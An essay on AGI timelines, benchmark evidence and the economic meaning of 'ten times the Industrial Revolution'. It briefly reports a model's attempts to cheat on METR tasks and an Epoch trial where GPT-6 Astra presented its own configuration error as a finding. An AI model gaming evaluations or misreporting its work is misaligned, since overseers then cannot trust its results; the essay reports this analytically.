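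The earlier calculation from Hassabis's even odds put the chance of AGI by 2031 between just over half and about two in three, depending on how quickly the known methods deliver. Faster research would push it towards the upper figure. If AI also doubled the rate of big ideas, the chance of AGI in the case where one is needed would rise from 45% to about 70%, and the overall chance to about four in five. These percentages are guesses, but if they are roughly right, speeding up work on known methods, where the evidence is best, would bring only about half of the benefit.

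### Mathematics as a precedent

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought his AI forecast forward in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

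Patel's change of mind is some evidence, because he does not run a laboratory and had been more cautious than Hassabis. The selection effect that weakens agreement among laboratory leaders therefore applies less to him. His new date for every field is close to the one Hassabis gave in Seoul, but Patel, unlike Hassabis, expects AI research to be automated first and to help automate the other fields.

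The precedent is apt in one respect. Solving a famous problem had seemed to require deep insight, but AI went from olympiad questions to Navier–Stokes in little more than a year. Models could gain research taste, which they now lack, just as suddenly.

But mathematicians had already stated the problems, and a computer could check the proofs. AI research shares these advantages only in part. A laboratory can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model predict text better, and this part of the work may well advance as mathematics did. It takes longer to judge whether a new approach to continual learning is worth two years of effort, because the early versions may do worse than the methods they would eventually replace.

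## The case for a later date: abilities that current systems lack

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it. He gave this estimate in a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

Hassabis and the sceptics who expect AGI to take longer agree on much of what AI still lacks. He gives about even odds that known methods will produce the missing abilities, and the sceptics think that much less likely.

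### What the sceptics expect

Erdil mainly doubts the "software-only singularity", in which recursive self-improvement continues for a long time on a fixed stock of chips and data before it stalls. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too thin. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

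According to Patel's summary, Erdil sees about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Full automation is a different event, but treating the two as the same gives a rough idea of the shape of his forecast. The chance is about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year from then until 2040, presumably because he expects the loop to work soon if it works at all. The total reaches about 27% by April 2031, Hassabis's original deadline, which is close to the 30% that Shane Legg's 2011 forecast implied. Full automation probably also requires more than AGI, because robots have to be built, so Erdil and Hassabis may be less than a decade apart.

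Erdil's forecast seems to have changed a lot. The first chapter of his spring 2025 interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would mean about 2055. A chapter title is only a rough guide to his median forecast, but even half that shift would be large for 19 months.

Yann LeCun objects more to the route than to the date. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. He thinks language models will not get there because text is too thin a record of the world. By his arithmetic, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

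16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But the comparison measures bytes rather than information, and one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. People born blind also develop general intelligence without any visual data. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds a different kind of system, so he entered 2026 more committed to his view.

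Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples and badly on problems that don't. He wants hybrids that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about ten tasks, which include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, so the bet favours him unless the chance that AI can do at least eight is above 91%, and we can infer little from it about his confidence.

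Some of the ten tasks look much easier now. The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to the video game task, at least for small games. Another task is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and the disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture came with a computer-checked main result. Marcus could fairly reply that a language model working with a proof-checker is the kind of hybrid he recommends.

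The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give no date in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) because they don't think AGI is a useful milestone. They argue that benchmarks reward what is easy to score, and that a system can be capable long before it is reliable. Kapoor hasn't obviously changed his mind. When METR released new measurements in November 2026, he welcomed its move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

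### Continual learning

A new employee may be of little use in the first week but very valuable after six months, because each correction has a lasting effect. Neuroscientists think that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and that the cortex absorbs them gradually, partly during sleep.

A language model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed once its developers release it. The model can learn during a conversation in the limited sense that it can use anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. But because the weights don't change, it loses what it learned when the window is cleared.

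Continuing to train the model on what happens to it is the obvious remedy, but adjusting its weights for a new fact damages old ones, because the same weights store many things at once. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). When they taught a model new facts by adjusting all its weights, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 89%. The common method of training a small add-on instead cut the score by 71%. Their method gave the model a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned as much, and its score fell by only 11%.

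Other groups are trying different designs. In Google's *Nested Learning* (2025), some parts of a network update often and others rarely, a little like the hippocampus and the cortex. Researchers at MIT had a model write its own training notes and rewarded it for notes that improved its later answers. These approaches suggest that forgetting is a tractable problem, but storing facts is easier than working out from a few vague complaints how to do a job better, as the employee does.

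Dwarkesh Patel, who called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in June 2025, has made the best-known argument that this gap matters. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) points out that a chain of companies was building practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if laboratories were close to a system that learned as people do, because such a system could learn Excel on the job. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because even with such a system, a company might prefer to teach Excel once and copy the result to millions of users.

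Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He now expects AI to automate AI research despite this gap. Kokotajlo similarly told Erdil that limitations such as needing far more data than people do would "melt away relatively quickly" once research sped up. On this view, automated researchers will invent continual learning, so the date depends on whether they can invent things. The tests on AI research have so far left that in doubt.

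Measurements of these abilities are poor. The clearest score is the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing long-term memories, and it is more than a year old. ARC-AGI-3 measures fast learning, but only within one game at a time.

### Memory

People remember the gist of a meeting but forget the wording, and they often recall what they need without deliberately searching for it. A language model keeps no such gist and works from the full text in its context window. In the standard design, it compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words. An office worker who reads, hears and says 20,000 words a day would fill it in about five weeks.

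Developers work around this by having agents keep notes in a file, search old records, or replace a long history with a summary. A summary may leave out details needed later, because the model has to write it before it is clear which ones will matter.

EconoTimes (2026) reports two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, and more than a third of the higher score depended on how engineers handled the model's memory. They achieved this gain without a new learning algorithm, which supports Hassabis's view that refining known techniques may be enough, at least for memory over the length of a game. The result is weaker evidence about jobs that require remembering a conversation from months earlier.

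### Long-term planning

A person can pursue a goal for years, divide it into smaller ones and drop those that stop making sense. A language model produces one token at a time, and its plan is mostly text it has written for itself. Developers can train it to plan by rewarding success, but a year-long project yields only one reward, at the end, and it is hard to tell which of a million steps contributed to it. Agents now keep written plans, check their progress against them and delegate parts to other agents.

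LeCun has long argued that such systems must go astray because errors accumulate. If each step has a probability *e* of a mistake from which the system can't recover, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* at 0.1%, the chance is 37% after 1,000 steps and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends on *e* staying constant. A model that corrects more of its own mistakes has a lower *e*, and halving *e* doubles the length of the tasks the model can finish.

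METR has measured that length since 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its test suite has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The researchers paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. They then ran each model six times on every task and fitted a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the model runs.

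GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

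A working year of 2,000 hours is between five and six doublings from a working week of 40 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a model released around May 2028 would have a horizon of one working year. That would fit Hassabis's October estimate of AGI in two to three years, and this projection is probably the best evidence against a date like 2040.

But the horizon covers a narrower kind of work than "a week's work" suggests. METR says that its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a newcomer with little background could do in two hours, and that someone who already knows the project would be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. Performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6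 Sol varied greatly with how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

Reliability matters as much as task length. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 40 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 8 hours. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, and on such a curve the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR can't measure the 99% task length accurately, and it expects that length to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% lengths. But an employer who needs near-certainty may have to wait several more years for a model that can do a week's work unsupervised.

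The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have therefore improved very quickly at carrying out long, well-specified jobs, but their ability to decide what is worth doing, which Hassabis also counts as part of planning, has not kept up.

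### World models

People can predict that a cup near the edge of a table will fall if the cat pushes it, and they can use such predictions to choose their actions. A language model learns a good deal about cups from text and pictures, but it is trained only to predict that data, so there is no guarantee that what it learns about the world is complete enough to act on.

Hassabis and LeCun both want world models but differ on how to build them. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates, frame by frame, a scene that a user can move through and change, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His design turns video into a compact numerical description and then predicts the description of the missing part. His former team at Meta trained one such system, V-JEPA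 2 (2025), on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

Sixty-two hours is very little, which counts in favour of LeCun's approach. But picking up a cup takes only a few seconds, and no one has yet shown that either system can simulate the consequences of a business decision, which is closer to what Hassabis wants.

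The available measurements are old. In June 2025, Meta researchers showed models videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Most models did no better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect. Models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to what they will be able to do at the end of 2026. A more current test is Erdil's prediction that by next year AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

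### Jagged intelligence

Researchers know some of the reasons models fail at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. For example, models receive words as tokens rather than letters, which is why earlier ones miscounted the letters in a word. Developers also find it easier to train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, than on tact or taste.

These causes don't fully explain jagged intelligence. Kim Jong-yoon, chief executive of the Korean AI company ScatterLab, asked at a roundtable before Google's anniversary event in Seoul why it occurs and when it would be solved. Son (2026) reports in DigitalToday that, according to Kim, even the frontier laboratories said they did not yet know exactly, and he was told that three or four fundamental innovations would be needed.

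This is second-hand, and Kim did not say who gave him the number. Hassabis usually speaks of one or two big ideas, and the difference has a large effect on the date. If AGI is equally likely to need three or four ideas, the earlier estimate of a 45% chance of having them by 2031 falls to about 5%. If AI research assistants doubled the rate of new ideas, the chance would still be only about 23%. Kim's source may have been counting smaller innovations than Hassabis does, which would arrive faster. But if the laboratories don't know the cause, nobody can be sure how many ideas it will take to fix the problem.

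Benchmarks show some of the unevenness between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index and 164 for software engineering, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. These scores are all high, and the gaps are fairly small. The gap between solving a problem and understanding what somebody wants is more serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the newer GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user asked for. That is one experienced user's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

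### Six models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested this more systematically by giving models the work its staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. Six models attempted five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. The graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

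A careful beginner would have avoided some of the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round, which again tested six models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to rate their own output above better human work.

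If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between them and OpenAI's did not rise. Anthropic's gain suggests that models could overcome this barrier soon, but OpenAI's result suggests that better benchmark scores don't guarantee it. A model that scores 82% can still fail most tasks. If a task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance on each.

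Epoch's sample is small and comes from one research organisation. The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index appeared in 2025. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% in 2026, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. Progress has been rapid, but Claude Fable 5 still left about five projects in six unfinished or below standard.

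Current systems look more capable on tests with clearly defined tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while AI's economic effects remained muted. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since benchmark tasks come with their instructions and materials already prepared.

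### Barriers that fell and barriers that held

Those who expect AGI sooner usually reply that the sceptics have been wrong before. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so a language model, however large, would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions easily 14 months later. In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and ChatGPT appeared that November.

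More recent doubts have fared no better in mathematics. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records his view that the age of scaling was ending and that 2026 would begin another age of research. Within a year, models had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to years of research and large bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Hassabis expects pre-training and reinforcement learning to be part of AGI, so 2026 looks more like a success for known methods than Sutskever's remarks suggested.

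Optimists have a poor record too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later AI reads many scans very well, but radiologists are still in demand because their work includes more than reading scans. Some of the sceptics' complaints still apply after several generations of models. In his 2022 essay, Marcus complained that language models make things up, and they still do. Patel listed continual learning among the missing abilities in 2025, and Hassabis did the same in 2026.

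Most of the barriers that AI overcame fastest involved tasks where a computer could score each attempt, so developers could train systems on them. The record of failed predictions therefore weakens Marcus's argument more than Kapoor's. Marcus's argument implies that networks will keep failing on unfamiliar problems, but they have now solved some very unfamiliar ones. Kapoor is concerned with work that is hard to score, where METR's and Epoch's November results still show a clear gap.

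The next year should help show which of these views is right. Even the cautious Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by then. If it can do that and learn each game without special training, the case for a date as late as 2040 will be much weaker. Patel's point about learning at work would need a different test, such as whether an agent is clearly better at a job after six months in it.

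## What ten times the Industrial Revolution would mean in numbers

Hassabis also predicted in Seoul that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, but he did not give a unit of measurement. Putting numbers on the claim requires choosing which years count as the Industrial Revolution, what to measure, and what to multiply by ten. Depending on those choices, the forecast could mean growth as fast as South Korea has already seen, or an average income a thousand times higher within a decade.

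### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison became widely known in August 2025, when Hassabis told the Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). He had used it about two weeks earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when asked about programmers' jobs. He expected "probably 10 times the impact", over ten years instead of 100, and later in the conversation said "10 times at least".

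Hassabis repeated the figures to Hannah Fry in December, to Bloomberg at Davos in January, and on 20VC and in Seoul in April. His hedges varied. In the Guardian he applied "maybe" only to the speed, but in his July 2026 essay he put "perhaps" before the whole comparison. The same essay likens AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire, and fire at least is in a different class from the Industrial Revolution.

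Hassabis gave his fullest explanation at Stanford Graduate School of Business. According to the school's transcript, he said that the change would take a decade instead of a century, which made it "like a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution", and that even this was "probably an underestimate". He added that it was probably enough for people to try to comprehend and deal with. He seems to have chosen the figure to make people prepare rather than calculated it.

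The century in this explanation comes from Hassabis's reading. In Versolexis's transcript, he told Fry that the Industrial Revolution took "roughly a century" and talked about textile machines, steam engines, displaced workers and the unions they had to create. *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the Davos interview, gives the revolution's length as about two generations. If that means 60 years, a change ten times faster would take six years.

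### British growth before, during and after

Income per head is a country's yearly output divided by its population, adjusted for inflation. Economic historians use this measure most, and it shows that the Industrial Revolution was surprisingly slow. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British income per head grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. At those rates, income slightly more than doubled in the first 614 years and did so again in the next 170.

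Estimates for shorter periods show when the growth came.

| Period | Yearly growth of British income per head |
|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | 1.22% |
| 1870–1913 | About 1% |
| 1950–2007 | A little over 2% |

Compounding the growth rates from 1760 to 1870 gives a total rise of 104% per person, or 0.65% a year. Most of the gain came after 1830, when the average person was only about 26% better off than in 1760.

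Britain's income per head rose slightly faster after the Black Death, and again in the second half of the seventeenth century, than it did after 1800. But the population fell in those earlier periods, so fewer people shared the land, whereas it more than tripled between 1760 and 1870. Broadberry thinks the important change was that Britain became more resilient, with few periods in which income shrank. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, similarly find no trend growth per person before the 1660s and two accelerations after that, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. If they are right, the Industrial Revolution was important because growth lasted, and comparing growth rates misses much of that importance.

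In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put growth at about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831, roughly six times the figure in the table. Such early estimates were too high partly because the records covered some industries much better than others. An influential index of industrial output was scaled up from data on only 56% of industry, which nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, two industries growing far faster than the rest. Later historians gave the missing weight to slower industries such as leather and food, and the sudden take-off largely disappeared from the estimates. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews the newer research and concludes that growth accelerated gradually.

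The revision shows that the result of multiplying these figures by ten depends heavily on which estimates are used. Ten times the growth rate of the early nineteenth century is 16% a year on the estimates of the 1960s, but 2.5% on the present ones.

### When wages followed

Hassabis often says he hopes to soften the upheaval this time, and much of the upheaval in Britain was about wages. Robert Allen, an economic historian, estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages kept pace with output after that, so on his account workers waited about sixty years for a proper share of the gains.

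Nicholas Crafts disagreed about the cause. Wages rose 12% and output per worker 16% between 1770 and 1820, according to his figures as summarised by ITIF (2020), a technology think tank in Washington. Productivity growth stayed below 0.4% a year until 1830 and reached about 0.8% only by 1860. So wages rose slowly mainly because there was little growth to share. Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* considers whether the period saw a productivity paradox or growth that favoured the rich. He also thought that even slow wage growth could be a good outcome when the population was rising so fast.

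The two sets of figures cover different years, and the gap may have opened mostly after 1820. The disagreement still matters for Hassabis's analogy, because if AI brings very fast growth from the start, Crafts's explanation for low wages will not apply. Any delay in wage growth will then be the kind Allen describes, in which the gains exist but go to people other than workers. At ten times the speed, Allen's sixty years would become six, which would also leave much less time to build the institutions that eventually ended the delay.

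### Measures other than income

Hassabis's examples are mostly about health and work, so this section applies the tenfold multiplication to those too. The figures are rounded, and the early ones are uncertain.

| Measure | Around 1760 | Around 1870 | Ten times the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, England | Mid-thirties | About 41 | Roughly 50 extra years |
| Share of British workers in farming | More than a third | Less than a fifth | More than 100 percentage points |
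| British coal output, tons a year | About 6 million | About 110 million | A rise of about 170-fold |

Fifty extra years would take life expectancy in South Korea from about 84 to about 134. The farming figure is impossible, because a share cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points. The same change ten times faster still makes sense, and would mean that close to a fifth of all workers moved to another kind of work in about eleven years. Hassabis seems to have something like this in mind for jobs, since he told Fry that the Industrial Revolution had moved working life away from agriculture and that "that level of change is going to happen again", which implies the same amount of change rather than ten times as much.

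Coal output rose about eighteenfold while income per head only doubled, so the result depends heavily on the measure used. Energy use grew less than coal output, because some of the coal replaced wood.

Hassabis credits the Industrial Revolution with modern medicine and with lower child mortality, the example he uses most. But about 15% of babies in England and Wales died before their first birthday in the 1840s, and about the same share did in the 1890s. The large fall came in the twentieth century, as did antibiotics and most vaccines. Hassabis takes the length of the Industrial Revolution from the classic period, which lasted about a century, but many of its benefits from the century after. If those benefits count, the change took at least twice as long as he says, and a tenth of that time is more than a decade.

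### What to multiply by ten

Suppose income per head doubles over a century. That is growth of 0.7% a year, close to Britain's historical rate. There are at least three ways to make this ten times bigger or faster.

The mildest is to keep the doubling and shorten the time. Income doubles in a decade, which takes growth of about 7% a year.

It is also possible to multiply the gain. A doubling adds 100% to income, and ten times that is 1,000%. An income of 100 would become 1,100, an elevenfold rise, and to achieve it in a decade takes

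11^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 27% a year.

"Ten times" could also mean repeating the doubling ten times, which would multiply income by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For that to happen in a decade, income would have to double every year, a growth rate of 100%.

South Korea's income per head is about $36,000. Over ten years, one doubling would raise it to about $72,000, an elevenfold rise would bring it to about $400,000, and ten doublings would bring it to about $37 million.

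The same sums with the historical figures give somewhat lower growth rates, mainly because the periods were longer than a century.

| | Doubling in 100 years | Britain, 1760–1870 | Britain, 1700–1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2-fold, 0.7% a year | 2.04-fold, 0.65% a year | 2.26-fold, 0.48% a year |
| Time allowed at ten times the speed | 10 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| Same rise | 7% a year | 6.7% a year | 4.9% a year |
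| Ten times the gain | 11-fold, 27% a year | 11-fold, 25% a year | 14-fold, 17% a year |
| Same rise ten times over | 1,024-fold, 100% a year | About 1,200-fold, 91% a year | About 3,400-fold, 61% a year |

If the Industrial Revolution is taken to include modern medicine, it covers a much longer period. British income per head is more than ten times what it was in 1760. If we treat this as exactly a tenfold rise over 260 years and allow AI 26 years, a tenth as long, matching the rise would require growth of about 9% a year. Ten times the gain would require about 19%. Repeating the tenfold rise ten times would make people ten billion times richer, which is not a plausible reading of the forecast.

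The speed-only version would be remarkable for a rich country but has precedents elsewhere. Korean income per head grew by nearly 7% a year from the early 1960s to 1990, doubling roughly once a decade. British growth during the Industrial Revolution was so slow that ten times that rate is only about three times Britain's rate in the decades after 1950.

### Which version fits his words

Hassabis clearly means more than a single doubling in a decade. He treats size and speed as separate factors and multiplies them, and a doubling in a decade would account only for the speed.

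His "hundred X" fits both an elevenfold and a thousandfold rise, so it helps less in choosing between them. If income doubles over a century, the average gain is 1% of the original income each year. If it rises elevenfold in a decade, the average gain is 100% of the original income each year, a hundred times as much. For a thousandfold rise in a decade, the factor of a hundred is in the growth rate. Income that doubles in a century grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.69% a year. Income that doubles every year, and so rises about a thousandfold in a decade, grows at 69%.

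An elevenfold rise is probably the better reading. Someone who says one flood did ten times the damage of another means ten times the total, not the same damage compounded ten times. This reading also gives similar growth rates, 17–27% a year, for every choice of dates tried here. A few of Hassabis's remarks suggest something larger. At Stanford he talked of using the resources of the whole solar system within "the next 10, 20, 30 years", which an average income of $400,000 would not obviously require.

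"Ten times faster" could also be misread to mean that change happens at ten times the rate. Ten times as much change would then take a century, as long as the original. Hassabis rules this out whenever he says "a decade instead of a century", but the reports from Seoul left that phrase out.

Economists often call growth "explosive" when the whole economy grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. A doubling in a decade falls far short of this, and a thousandfold rise far exceeds it. The elevenfold rise comes close, at 27% a year per head in the round-number example, or about 28% in total if the population grows by 1% a year. Given how rough the comparison is, it seems fair to treat Hassabis as predicting explosive growth or something very near it. Most economists do not expect growth that fast.

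Multiplying the growth of the whole British economy instead would put the claim clearly above the threshold. Total output rose 6.8-fold between 1760 and 1870, and ten times that gain in eleven years would require growth of about 45% a year. But much of the original rise came from population growth, so this version makes sense only if AI systems count as extra workers.

### Whether anyone could test it

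Hassabis gives no upper limit, which is the strongest sign that he means the comparison loosely. He says "10 times at least" and "probably an underestimate", so only a smaller change could count against him. He also names no measure, so if incomes grew slowly, he could concede that and point to better health instead.

The forecast can still be tested against income per head in the leading economies ten years after AGI arrives. If income has not doubled by then, even the mildest version of the forecast will have failed, at least as a claim about income. If it has risen elevenfold, Hassabis will have been right. A threefold rise would be faster than anything a rich country has experienced, but people would still disagree about whether it met the forecast.

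Current growth figures do not refute Hassabis's forecast. According to Versolexis, he applied the comparison on 20VC to "the coming of AGI", and by his definition AGI has not arrived. At Stanford he complained that economists ask him where AI is in GDP. He replied that it would be ten times the Industrial Revolution, so they should start planning. This repeats his forecast without supporting it, but the economists' question is also too early, much as it would have been too early to look for steam power in the national income of 1760. The Decoder reports that he considers AI somewhat overhyped over the next year and underappreciated over about ten years.

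Dating the change from AGI also delays any test of the forecast. If AGI arrives in 2029, Hassabis's decade runs to 2039, and a strict definition of AGI would let someone argue that the decade has not begun. He is not entirely consistent about this starting point, since he told Fridman he expected disruption to programmers' work over the next five to ten years, some of which would come before AGI.

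The elevenfold version could fail sooner. If the AI transition followed the British pattern from 1760 to 1870, including the slow start, but took eleven years, a doubling of income would mean growth of about 3.3% a year for the first seven years, which might look like an ordinary boom, and about 13% a year for the last four. An elevenfold rise would mean about 20% a year for the first seven years and 34% for the last four. GDP would probably understate the gain, as it does with free software today, because statisticians would struggle to value so many new and cheaper services. But growth of 20% a year would be hard to miss. If it has not appeared within three or four years of a system that Hassabis accepts as AGI, the elevenfold version will look doubtful.

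## Whether an economy could change that fast

In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough". In McDowell's Stanford transcript, he says he is "a little bit astounded" that they respond to news of AI by asking where it shows up in GDP, the total value of what a country produces.

Two months later, many economists said publicly that they took the possibility seriously. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed *We Must Act Now*, a four-sentence statement. Newsday quotes its warning of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Reuters counted 15 Nobel laureates among the signers, but the organisers' release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and Fortune (2026) both give 16, which is probably right.

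The signers claimed much less than Hassabis did. They wrote that AI "may" become radically more powerful and "could" transform the economy, so someone who thought this only 10% likely could honestly have signed. Some of them work for AI companies. Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

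Daron Acemoglu of MIT is a more surprising name on the list, because he is the best-known sceptic about AI and growth. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or roughly 0.7% in total over a decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Both estimates cover only the limited set of tasks that AI could do, or would soon be able to do, around the time of GPT-4. They are therefore a poor guide to the effects of AGI, and Acemoglu can consistently stand by his estimate while wanting governments to prepare for something bigger.

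### What economists expect if AI succeeds

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, as well as AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and members of the public, to forecast economic growth. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year around 2030, slightly faster than official forecasts of about 2%.

The researchers also asked what would happen under a "rapid" progress scenario. By 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and compress years of research into months or days. Robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenario is at least close to what Hassabis means by AGI, and in robotics it probably goes further.

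Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% a year in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050. The AI specialists expected 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The economists' 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Growth of 7% would double output in ten years, which only just meets the mildest reading of Hassabis's tenfold claim.

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. That figure is probably out of date, because they answered before AI solved the famous mathematical problems of 2026. Their growth forecasts for the scenario are less outdated, because the economists were already assuming AI more capable than today's. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would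 improve. Someone could therefore accept Hassabis's date for AGI and still reject his claim about its impact.

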